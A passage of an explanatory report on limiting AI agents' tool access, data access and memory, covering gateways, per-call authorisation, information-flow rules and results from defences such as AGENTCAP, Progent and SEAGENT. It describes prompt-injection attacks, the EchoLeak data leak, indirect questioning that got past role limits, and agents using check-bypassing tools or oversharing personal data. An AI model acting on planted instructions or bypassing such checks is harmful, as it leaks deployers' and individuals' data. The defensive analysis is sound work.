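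The portal's access controls had not kept the agent out, so any further limit had to come from OpenAI. A list of approved websites might not have been enough, since a health researcher could have good reason to use the portal's public statistics. To keep the agent out of the other files, the software would have had to check each page or file the agent requested, not just the site.

OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, of the Medicare portal access on 10 September, nearly three months after it happened, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In November, the Australian government announced plans to make companies report AI breaches and to create a regulator, The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports. A reporting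 duty helps the victim respond, but it applies only after someone has noticed the breach.

### Whose authority the agent uses

A gateway has to identify the caller before it can decide whether to allow a call. IMDA wants each agent to have a unique identity. Software should be able to verify that identity cryptographically, so that another program can't pose as the agent. One central system should issue all the identities, so that the organisation can see which agents it has and remove those it no longer needs.

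Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which determines whether to allow the action. A valid credential can prove that a request to pay a supplier came from the invoice agent, but not that anyone in the accounts department wanted the supplier to receive that amount. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that software should decide whether to authorise each tool call as it is made, instead of granting broad access when the agent starts.

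The gateway also has to identify who the agent is acting for. When the invoice agent goes through the inbox each night, it acts as itself, with the permissions its department has given it. If a trainee asks it to pay a particular bill, it acts for the trainee. IMDA recommends recording whether the agent is acting as itself or for a user, and says that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Surapani and colleagues add that the deployer may forbid something the user would otherwise have the right to do.

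An agent acting for someone should therefore do only what both its own permissions and that person's permissions allow. If the trainee can approve bills only up to €500, the agent should refuse to pay €1,450 at the trainee's request, even though it could pay the same bill on its nightly run. Without this rule, anyone in the company who could message the agent could use it as a confused deputy to do things their own permissions don't allow.

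IMDA concedes that current identity systems are poor at managing agents' permissions. Most are designed for one person with a fixed set of permissions, but an agent may serve several people with different permissions and start sub-agents.

Organisations can also make credentials expire quickly. IMDA recommends limiting authority to a set period or a single session, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Expiry doesn't help much against prompt injection, because the attacker misuses the agent while its credentials are still valid. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a system that limited only how long credentials lasted and how many calls could be made. In one scenario, this system let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. In the same scenario, the paper's full set of checks blocked all three malicious calls and still let the agent finish its work.

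### One payment from request to decision

AGENTCAP is a software layer between an agent and its MCP servers. Its example policy covers a bank account, but the same steps would work for the invoice agent. Suppose the agent has read a bill for €1,450 from supplier 118.

1. The model proposes a payment and states a purpose, here "pay invoice". The software passes the proposal to a policy engine, a program that applies the deployer's rules, together with the identities of the agent and the session.
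2. The policy engine checks the agent. It refuses if the agent is under suspension or has too low a trust score, a number that falls after refused or abnormal calls.
3. It then checks the request. The tool must be in the catalogue, the stated purpose must be on the tool's list, and the protected arguments must have support from a trusted source.
4. It checks the session. The agent must already hold any permission that the rules require first, such as the one for looking up purchase orders, and must not end up with a combination that they prohibit.
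5. If everything is in order, the policy engine issues a token, a signed digital permit. In the example policy, a token for sending money is valid for 30 seconds and one call.
6. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and the remaining number of calls. It also confirms that the token belongs to this agent and matches this action, and only then forwards the call to the payment system.

If any check fails, the call never reaches the payment system. The software records the reason and returns it to the agent, which can look for a permitted way to continue. The checks add very little delay. The median was less than 0.2 milliseconds for each part that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed.

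The test in step 3 depends on where a value came from. The policy engine rejects an account number that appears only in an emailed invoice, because anyone could have written the email, but the payment can go ahead if the number is also in the company's supplier file. Amounts are harder to check, because a bill for chairs plus delivery may not match any figure in the purchase order. A strict rule would then reject an honest supplier's bill. The deployer can exempt the amount from the test and rely on a ceiling, or send such bills to a person.

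Punishing refused calls can also block legitimate work. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 by default, and each abnormal event, including a refusal, reduces the score by 30%. Three such events take it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, when the software suspends the agent. But the example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so a single refusal stops payments. Each normal event closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the agent would then need 79 normal events to get back above 0.8. If a deployer copied these settings, one mistyped supplier number could stop the day's payments.

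AGENTCAP applies a similar logic to sub-agents. An agent may pass on permission only for the same action on the same resource. The sub-agent's permit can't last longer or allow more calls than the original, and each handover reduces the number of further handovers allowed. In tests, the software rejected all nine attempts to widen inherited authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. These conditions limit each sub-agent only in relation to the agent above it, so the deployer also needs a shared budget to limit what several sub-agents spend together.

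### How much a limit can prevent

The accounts department now sets three rules. The agent may pay only suppliers on record, no payment may exceed €2,000, and a day's payments may total at most €20,000. The payment tool takes a supplier number and an amount, and the payment system looks up the bank account. The model therefore cannot supply an account number, whether by mistake or because someone planted one in an invoice.

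The gateway then limits the daily loss to €20,000. It executes a payment only if the amount is greater than zero and at most €2,000, and if the total paid that day, which starts at zero, would not exceed €20,000. Because these checks don't depend on how the model chose the payment, the limit holds even if the model is careless or an attacker fully controls it.

The reasoning does depend on the software around the model, in these ways:

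- Every payment has to pass through the gateway. If the agent also has a browser that is logged in to the bank, the ceiling is worthless.
- The agent must not be able to edit the supplier file, the limits or the running total.
- The gateway has to check and update the total in one operation. Otherwise, two payments of €2,000 that arrive together when the total is €18,000 could both pass, and the day would end at €22,000.
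- Amounts must be positive, because a negative payment would lower the total and make room for more.
- All copies of the agent and all its sub-agents must share one total.

Even a perfect gateway would let ten wrong payments of €2,000 through, because each goes to a real supplier and is within the limit. The agent might have paid for goods that never arrived, or paid the same bills twice. Together the payments come to exactly €20,000, so the gateway would refuse an eleventh that day, but the next morning the total would return to zero. Because the limit only restricts how much the company can lose each day, the total loss depends on how soon a person spots the error. If nobody notices for five working days, it can reach €100,000.

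The rules also stop some correct payments. A genuine bill for €2,400 has to go to a clerk. On a day with 25 genuine bills of €1,000, five have to wait. If the department raises the ceilings to avoid this, it also raises the amount it could lose.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, uses a similar arrangement for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, its human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use, limits expense claims and caps the total bank transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Hardware separate from the agent checks every action against this credential, blocks whatever falls outside it and keeps a log. The hardware also holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons for any warnings. Terminal 3's account in IMDA's framework gives no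 figures for errors or blocked actions. A cap on the total would not by itself catch an overpayment to one employee offset by an underpayment to another.

Limits on the combined effect of many actions are less common in research than limits on single calls. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified such limits as one of the main unsolved problems. Software can cap total spending by adding up the amounts, but it's much harder to limit the joint effect of different steps that are each permitted, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email.

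### What agents do without outside limits

Zhang and colleagues tested how agents use powerful tools when only the model's own judgement can stop an attack. They wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average. They also wrote 50 malicious instructions with plausible reasons attached, and placed these in outside material that the agents read while working. The attacks were designed to steal or destroy data, disrupt computer systems, use up resources or tamper with a user's work. They tested each model on 500 attack cases in each of two modes. In one, known as ReAct, the agent chose its next tool after seeing each result, and in the other it wrote a complete plan before carrying it out.

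| Model | Attack success, choosing step by step | Attack success, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Deepseek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the models resist attacks, probably because the plan reminded them of the original task. But no software enforced the plans, and most attacks still worked. The models were more likely to ask for confirmation when they recognised that an action would do irreversible damage. Attacks that tampered with a user's work, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, succeeded more often in most settings.

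These results show that a deployer can't count on models like these to protect the tools it gives them. The rates don't predict how often real agents will fall victim to attacks, because Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to be persuasive and most outside material contains no attacks. The researchers also didn't report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, so the results don't show whether planning first made the agents less useful.

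### What enforced limits achieve, and what they cost

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested limits that software enforces on each tool call. A Progent rule specifies a tool and which arguments it may receive, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. The deployer can write fixed rules that always take priority. A language model writes the other rules to suit the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more.

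In one example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read messages and post there. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

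A planted instruction can also mislead a language model that writes rules. Progent therefore has a second program compare the old and new rules by formal logic. New rules take effect at once unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them first. An attacker who misleads the model still can't expand what the agent is allowed to do without that approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against two collections of attacks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work, and ASB covers ten other settings. When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The AgentDojo rate also fell for agents using other models, from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B.

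In the main tests, the software automatically approved every request for wider permissions, so the formal guarantee did not produce these results. The first set of rules, written before the agent read any outside material, already cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every extension, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes to the rules widened them, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

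Progent also did better than a defence that only chose which tools to give the agent for each task. If a task required sending an email, that defence could either withhold the email tool, which stopped the agent from finishing the task, or allow it, which let an attacker use it to write to anyone. Limits on a tool's arguments matter most when the agent needs the tool and an attacker also wants it.

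Shi and colleagues reported that Progent left agents about as useful as before, but when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it again on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, they found that it made the agent less useful. Without attacks, the agent completed 79 of 97 ordinary tasks with no defence, 76 with another defence, AGENTCAP, and 66 with Progent. Under attack, it completed 73.61% of users' tasks with no defence, 74.88% with AGENTCAP and 59.64% with Progent. The two defences stopped attacks about equally well. The agent completed fewer tasks with Progent because the generated rules often allowed only values that the model had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls.

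The comparison comes from AGENTCAP's developers, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao. They wrote AGENTCAP's rules by hand, using descriptions of the tools and of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, and finalised them before the test, whereas Progent's model had to write rules for each task as it arrived. A company whose agent does the same few jobs every day could write rules by hand, but for an assistant that takes any request, generated rules may be the only practical choice, despite their higher cost.

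AGENTCAP's full results cover 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another collection, whose attacks either cause direct harm or steal data:

| Test | Model | Attack success, without and with AGENTCAP | Users' tasks completed under attack, without and with | Fewer ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3 of 97 |
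| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 2 of 51 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 1 of 51 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the reductions in attack success are much too large for that. The same rules stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 but not every attack on GPT-4o, which suggests that outside limits and a better model work well together.

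Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some only tried to make the agent write a false or harmful answer, which involves no tool call and so never reaches the gateway. Others used an argument that the rules didn't protect. In the third kind, the value arrived in a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Better rules would have stopped the last two kinds, but someone would have had to think of those rules beforehand.

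Rules can also be too strict without anyone noticing. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks a policy before an agent uses it. In a set of rules for a customer-service agent, it found that the agent could never call a tool for deleting customers, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited. They didn't test attackers who study the rules and adapt to them, so the zeros in the table apply only to a fixed set of attacks.

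### Telling an agent which tools are powerful

Even when limits are enforced, an agent can often choose between permitted tools, some more powerful than its task requires. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether privilege labels would lead agents to choose the less powerful ones. They ran eight models through 544 scenarios without any attacker. In one scenario, an agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Three ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. Three high-privilege tools also work, but they bypass the checks, for example by writing directly to the database.

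Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error the first time the agent called it and worked the second time. The agent therefore never needed a high-privilege tool. In some runs, the researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". In others, they told the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry before turning to anything stronger. A further set of runs combined the labels with the instruction:

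| Model | Used a high-privilege tool, with neither → with both | Completed the task, with neither → with both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% → 63.4% | 76.8% → 76.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% → 67.5% | 99.4% → 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% → 2.0% | 82.0% → 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 66.7% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 92.8% → 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 96.0% → 90.4% |
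| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 66.9% → 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 19.9% → 23.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. With Qwen3.5-397B, they halved the share of scenarios in which the agent used one before trying all the ordinary tools, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In one case, the agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then chose the high-privilege tool despite the labels. When it also had the instruction, it tried the first tool again, and the call succeeded.

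The content of the labels mattered. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's typical response time did not reduce early use of high-privilege tools in any of the eight models, and DeepSeek-v3.2's early use of them rose from 18.6% to 30.7%.

An agent that rarely uses high-privilege tools may still be working badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried the three ordinary tools once, then stopped and reported the errors, which was safe but left most tasks undone. After an error, Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist, and did so more often when it had the labels.

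The errors caused most of the high-privilege tool use in the two smaller Qwen models, the only models of this kind that Parkinson and colleagues also tested without errors. When every tool worked the first time, these agents used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. A deployer could therefore have the software retry a call after a temporary error, before the model sees the error and looks for another way. Labels and instructions are also easy to add, but even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessary high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If the agent's job never requires such a tool, the deployer can prevent its use entirely by not providing it.

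## How is an agent's access to data limited?

Limiting which tools an agent can use does not limit the data those tools return. The same file search returns far more through an administrator's account than through a clerk's. Once a document is in the context, the model can repeat it in an answer, an email or the reference line of a payment. A deployer can check permissions when the agent retrieves data, keep sensitive fields from the model, or track what the agent has read and restrict where it can send anything afterwards.

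### Retrieval that respects the user's permissions

Many office agents find information through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the company's documents into passages and stores them in an index, a searchable copy. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's context. This creates a risk if the software that builds the index can read everything. A personnel folder that only three managers can open, for example, is then copied into the index without its restrictions.

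Permission-aware retrieval stores each passage with its document's access control list, which records who may open the document. The search checks that list against the identity of the person asking and drops any passage that person could not open, before the model sees it. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), a case study of a company's chatbot, found that retrieval made answers more relevant and accurate but also created more ways for data to leak. It recommends checking the access control list of every document and masking highly confidential information before indexing. Its tests also showed that guardrails that worked in English could fail in Chinese. A filter that scans the chatbot's answers for secrets is therefore a poor substitute for the permission check, which works the same way in any language.

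The check works only if there is a person whose permissions it can look up. The invoice agent's nightly run has no such person, so the search has to use the agent's own permissions. The permission lists also have to be accurate, as with the simple agents that Microsoft's employees build.

City Developments, a Singapore property company, built an internal system that answers managers' questions about the business. A supervisor agent identifies which domain of data a question concerns, checks the user's role and passes the question to a second agent that handles that domain. If the user has no right to the domain, the system should block the request before retrieving anything. Before the launch, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested this with seven user accounts and four domains, in a trial that IMDA includes in its framework. The testers logged in to restricted accounts and tried to reach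 forbidden data through indirect questions. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with those an authorised account received, to see whether real data had leaked.

The system generally blocked direct requests for forbidden data. It also refused an indirect question in a new session, but answered the same question after the testers had asked several legitimate ones. A long conversation did not work without the indirect wording. The testers also offered partly correct information, which the system sometimes confirmed or corrected.

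City Developments then fixed the flaw, and a second round of tests confirmed that the route was closed. As a side effect, the system stopped explaining which agents and databases it used to reach an answer, and refused such questions as out of scope. The testing took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments about 50.

The company's rule was exact, since a role either includes a domain or doesn't. The failure suggests that enforcement depended partly on how the agents interpreted the conversation. A database that checks the user's account on every query applies the same limits however many questions the user has asked.

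### Keeping sensitive fields away from the model

Some tasks use data that the model never needs to read. The invoice agent, for example, identifies the suppliers it pays by number instead of by bank account. Terminal 3's payroll design goes much further by keeping salaries and bank details in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that other software can't look into. According to the company's account in IMDA's framework, the data never leaves that hardware, and the calculations happen there too.

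Terminal 3 says that this eliminates the risk of a leak from the agent's context. That is plausible for the fields themselves, because even an attacker who controls the model can't copy them from there. But the agent also can't notice a salary that is ten times too high, so software inside the protected area has to check for such errors.

An agent can also work out restricted data from results it is allowed to see. Suppose a payroll tool hides individual salaries but reports monthly department totals. If one person leaves, nothing else changes, and the total falls from €48,000 in June to €44,200 in July, the agent can calculate that the person earned €3,800 in June. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) therefore treats the right to infer something as separate from the right to read data. Software can refuse to give totals that differ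 by one person, but only if someone has anticipated this kind of inference.

A deployer can also give an agent a separate dataset. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, lets its internal agents see as much company information as possible. Its public-facing agent, Howard, has only a dataset prepared for that role, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. However, the internal agents choose what goes into the dataset, so the separation depends partly on their judgement of what is sensitive.

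Computer-use agents are harder to shield from data because they take in whatever is on the screen. The trial by Google and the Singapore government bodies also examined what such agents disclose. It ran for about four months from August 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). In one test case, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details that the application didn't require, to see whether it would leave them out. In what the organisers called a significant number of cases, it entered some of these details in the form.

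IMDA reports that the agent's recorded reasoning showed it sometimes considered the extra details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it received. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains But Also Significant Risks* adds that the agent occasionally asked a person to confirm before entering the extra details. The agent overshared without being attacked, because it had the data and misjudged what the form needed.

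IMDA suggests that such findings can lead to more specific instructions in the prompt. Software can limit access more firmly by passing on only the fields the form asks for, which is easy when the form is fixed and known. On an unfamiliar website, a person or program first has to work out what the agent needs. The screenshots these agents rely on may also capture identity numbers or financial details that happen to be visible. Some of the extra information is useful, since background about the applicant helps the agent interpret questions and complete the form correctly.

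### What data protection law asks

The agent in the Singapore trial failed to do what the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation calls data minimisation. Under this principle, an organisation may use only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. A related principle, purpose limitation, requires the organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Both principles apply only to information about identifiable people, so they cover an employee's salary and the name of a supplier's sales manager, but not a price list.

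Suppose the accounts department gives the invoice agent a second job, checking each month that payroll matches the budget. Minimisation means the agent should get salary figures without names if it doesn't need the names for the check. Purpose limitation means it shouldn't use those figures when it disputes a bill with a supplier, even though the same agent does both jobs for the same department.

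IMDA's 2026 framework, which is guidance, not law, makes an organisation's leaders responsible for setting limits on agents' data access. IMDA also tells organisations to explain to users how an agent collects, stores and uses their data, and to obtain explicit consent where necessary. An organisation that uses a vendor's agent may not be able to see what the agent infers from conversations or where it stores those inferences. IMDA advises asking the vendor to disclose this, and keeping sensitive data away from the agent if the vendor's controls are inadequate. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also wants to reduce unnecessary use of data, but says that how to balance privacy with a more helpful, personalised agent needs further work.

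Ordinary permissions can't fully express purpose limitation, because they record who may open the salary table but not what for. A deployer could ask the model to state its purpose with each request, as AGENTCAP does, but a misled model may state a false one. It is safer for the software to take the purpose from whatever started the run, such as the monthly payroll schedule or the arrival of an invoice. The software can then allow access to the salary table only in payroll runs.

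### When permitted steps add up to a leak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email into the model's context along with internal documents. The instructions could then lead the model to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would load the address automatically, sending the details to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

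Permission-aware retrieval doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the documents, and an answer may normally contain a web address. The harm came from the sequence of these steps, which let text from an outsider direct where internal data went.

Data can also leak without an attacker. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a report from customer records, financial data and competitors' prices, and then emails it to someone outside the company. Each step is permitted on its own. A content filter might catch an identity number in the email, but it would be much less likely to detect a paragraph that paraphrases a secret plan.

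Banks have long used information barriers to separate staff who advise on a company's pending merger from staff who trade its shares. An agent with access to both sides can cross the barrier by reading data from one and then the other, and its permissions would allow each read. A list of permitted tools does not take into account what the agent did earlier.

### Rules that take account of earlier steps

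Kaptein and colleagues' answer is to judge each proposed step in the light of the steps before it. They call the sequence of steps a path, and define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far, including the input and output of every step.
- s\* is the step the agent wants to take next.
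- Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents, for example of which agent has read which kind of data.

The result is the probability that the step would break the rule. The same inputs must always produce the same number, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only A and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't. An instruction in the prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it only makes some paths less likely.

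The invoice agent needs salary data for its payroll check, and it needs email to ask suppliers about mistakes on their bills. The company allows both, but not in one run. To enforce this, the software keeps two markers for each run, one for having read salary data and one for having emailed a supplier. The policy returns 1 if the agent proposes either action after having done the other, and 0 otherwise:

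| Run | Proposed step | Already done in this run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Search the purchase orders | Neither | 0, allowed |
| Invoice | Email the supplier about a price | Neither | 0, allowed |
| Invoice | Read the salary table | Emailed a supplier | 1, refused |
| Payroll | Read the salary table | Neither | 0, allowed |
| Payroll | Send the total to the finance director | Read salary data | 0, allowed |
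| Payroll | Email a supplier | Read salary data | 1, refused |

The agent asks to read the salary table in both runs, but the rule blocks it only in the run where it has already sent an email. An access control list would have to allow both requests or refuse both. A company worried only about leaks could drop the part of the rule that blocks the salary table, because an email that has already gone can't contain salaries the agent reads later. Keeping that part prevents the agent from both reading salaries and sending email in the same run, whichever it tries first.

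Kaptein and colleagues point out that most such rules need only a few values that the software updates as the agent works, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far. The software therefore doesn't have to go through the whole path at each step, so the checks should add little delay compared with the model's own running time.

The rule has gaps that the company must close. In a payroll run, the agent could write a salary into its supplier notes and read it in a later run, when both markers are blank again, so the software has to block such notes or label them as salary data. The supplier also sees a payment's reference line, so the payment tool has to count as a way of sending data out. The rule can be too strict in other cases. After the agent has read the salary table, it can't even tell a supplier that a payment is on its way, because the rule depends on what the agent has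 read, not on what the email contains. The company can get around this by sending that email from a new run with an empty context.

Policies can also give results between 0 and 1. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a policy scores any attempt to send data outside the company by dividing the highest sensitivity rating of the data the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. If the agent has accessed salaries, rated 4 out of 5, an outgoing email scores 0.8. When several policies apply, the software combines their scores into the probability that the step breaks at least one policy. With a second policy at 0.5, this is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The company decides at what score the software should stop the task or refer it to a person.

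These numbers are less exact than they look. Someone chose the rating of 4 out of 5, and it does not measure how often such emails cause harm. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so two rules triggered by the same fact will raise the score twice. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of risk among the open problems. They do account for the work lost to caution, since software that refused everything would prevent all violations but leave the agents unable to do any work. They ask the organisation to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations below a fixed limit.

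The software can prevent a violation only if it checks each step before the agent takes it. If a vendor runs the agent and gives the customer only its logs, the customer can apply the same rules afterwards, but only to detect leaks.

Kaptein and colleagues present no experiment, and two of the three work for a company, Kyvvu. They show that a rule about sequences has to take the sequence into account, which is almost a matter of logic. Their argument can't show how many leaks such rules would prevent in practice or how much legitimate work the rules would block.

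### Following data through a graph

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests SEAGENT, a system built on a similar idea. While agents work, SEAGENT maintains an information-flow graph, a map of which agents, tools and databases have passed data to one another. The deployer gives each agent, tool and database security labels in advance and writes rules about which routes through the graph are acceptable. When an agent proposes a step that would complete a forbidden route, SEAGENT blocks the step or asks the user. For the invoice agent, one forbidden route would run from the salary table through the agent to the email tool.

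In one of Ji and colleagues' scenarios, a smart home agent lets guests leave messages but opens the front door only for the owner. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to open the door, and the owner later asks the agent to read out the messages. Because the agent is now working for the owner, a check on the door tool alone would allow the call. A flow rule can refuse it because the instruction came from a guest. SEAGENT also tracks data between turns of a conversation and between agents.

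No attack succeeded against SEAGENT in Ji and colleagues' tests, which included AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the test collections that AGENTCAP's developers also used. The attacks covered planted instructions, poisoned documents in a retrieval database, untrustworthy third-party agents, and agents that tricked more powerful ones into acting for them. An agent protected by SEAGENT completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own model, cut task success by up to 34% and blocked up to 20% of legitimate work that required several tools. Tracking data therefore seems to interfere less with ordinary work than isolating every tool.

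Ji and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it to. The agent in the Singapore trial overshared without being prompted by an attacker. A flow rule might not have prevented this, because the applicant's data was supposed to go into the application form and only some of the fields were unnecessary. Preventing it requires labelling individual fields or giving the agent less data to begin with. When labels apply to whole tools and databases, a mailbox that holds both salary letters and advertising also gets only one label, which will be too strict for the advertising or too lax for the letters.

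### Permissions spread across several agents

The company could instead split the invoice agent in two. A payroll agent would read salaries but have no email tool, and a supplier agent would send emails but have no access to salaries. Each would satisfy least privilege, but salaries could still reach a supplier if the payroll agent saved its report in a folder that the supplier agent searches. IMDA warns that agents that share context and intermediate results are more likely to pass sensitive data to a less secure agent. It recommends limiting shared memory and having agents exchange structured messages instead of free text.

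Kaptein and colleagues' shared record could catch such a transfer while it happens. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for dangerous combinations beforehand, from the permissions alone. Parisel draws a map of which agents could influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. To keep the map manageable, it includes a link only if the pair's permissions reach far enough across the organisation. The distance between two resources is

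d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. The whole organisation has depth 0, its main divisions depth 1, and so on. F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. Two highly sensitive resources in the same small team are close together, while two that have only the whole company in common are far apart.

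In Parisel's example, one agent requests a release of restricted material and writes the evidence for the request. A second agent reads the evidence and decides. The first agent can also write a market-risk report in the finance department, and the second can read a deployment policy in engineering. Both departments belong to the operations division, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.219. This reaches the threshold, so the method adds the link to the map. It then flags the pair, because the agent that requests the release can influence the agent that approves it. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately might find nothing wrong.

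The result depends heavily on the threshold, which the organisation chooses. Parisel sets it at exactly the distance between finance and engineering. Raising it to 0.22 would remove three of the four links in the example, including this one. A link shows only that influence is possible, not that any data has moved. Parisel also treats every direct channel between agents as two-way, which will produce false alarms. The method is therefore useful for listing combinations that a person should examine. For the payroll and supplier agents, that person could remove the supplier agent's read access to the shared folder, or have the gateway check each file's label before the agent opens it.

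## What may an agent remember, and can it be made to forget?

Rules about what an agent has read usually reset with each run, but its memory carries over. A false statement that the invoice agent saves in March can still mislead it in June. The deployer must therefore decide what the agent may store, who may see it later and how to remove it.

### Kinds of memory

The context is an agent's working memory. It disappears when the run ends, except for any part the software saves, which is called persistent memory. A model with a larger context can read more old invoices in one run, but a larger context doesn't by itself save anything for the next run. Memory also differs from retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages in documents. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember* that a memory system must also decide what to store, when to update it, how to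 delete it and how to settle conflicts.

A stored event records something that happened, for example that supplier 118 sent a bill on 3 March and the agent paid it. A stored fact is a general statement not tied to a particular occasion, such as "supplier 118 bills delivery separately". A user profile collects facts about one person, for example that a manager likes figures in a table and never answers on Fridays. Agents can also store procedures they have learned, which amounts to changing the agent.

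An event is fairly easy to check against other records, such as the payment system's log. A fact is more convenient to reuse but harder to check, because the evidence for it may be gone. A profile is almost always personal data, and the person it describes may not know it exists, since many systems automatically select what to store. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, 96% of which the systems had created without the user's authorisation.

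### The life of one memory

Suppose the invoice agent notices for the third time that a bill from supplier 118 exceeds the purchase order by exactly the delivery charge. A note about this could go through the following stages:

| Stage | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model suggests saving "supplier 118 bills delivery separately" | A list of the kinds of information the agent may save |
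| Checked | Software compares the note with the rules and with existing notes | Refusal, or confirmation by a person |
| Written | Software saves the note | A provenance record (source, date and run) and an expiry date |
| Retrieved | The next bill from supplier 118 brings the note back into the context | A check on who is asking and whether the note is still valid |
| Summarised | Software merges several notes into "furniture suppliers charge extra for delivery" | Links from the summary to each original note |
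| Withdrawn | The supplier starts to include delivery, and software marks the note as out of date | A filter that keeps withdrawn notes out of the context |
| Deleted | Software removes the note and everything it derived from it | Test questions to confirm that the information is gone |

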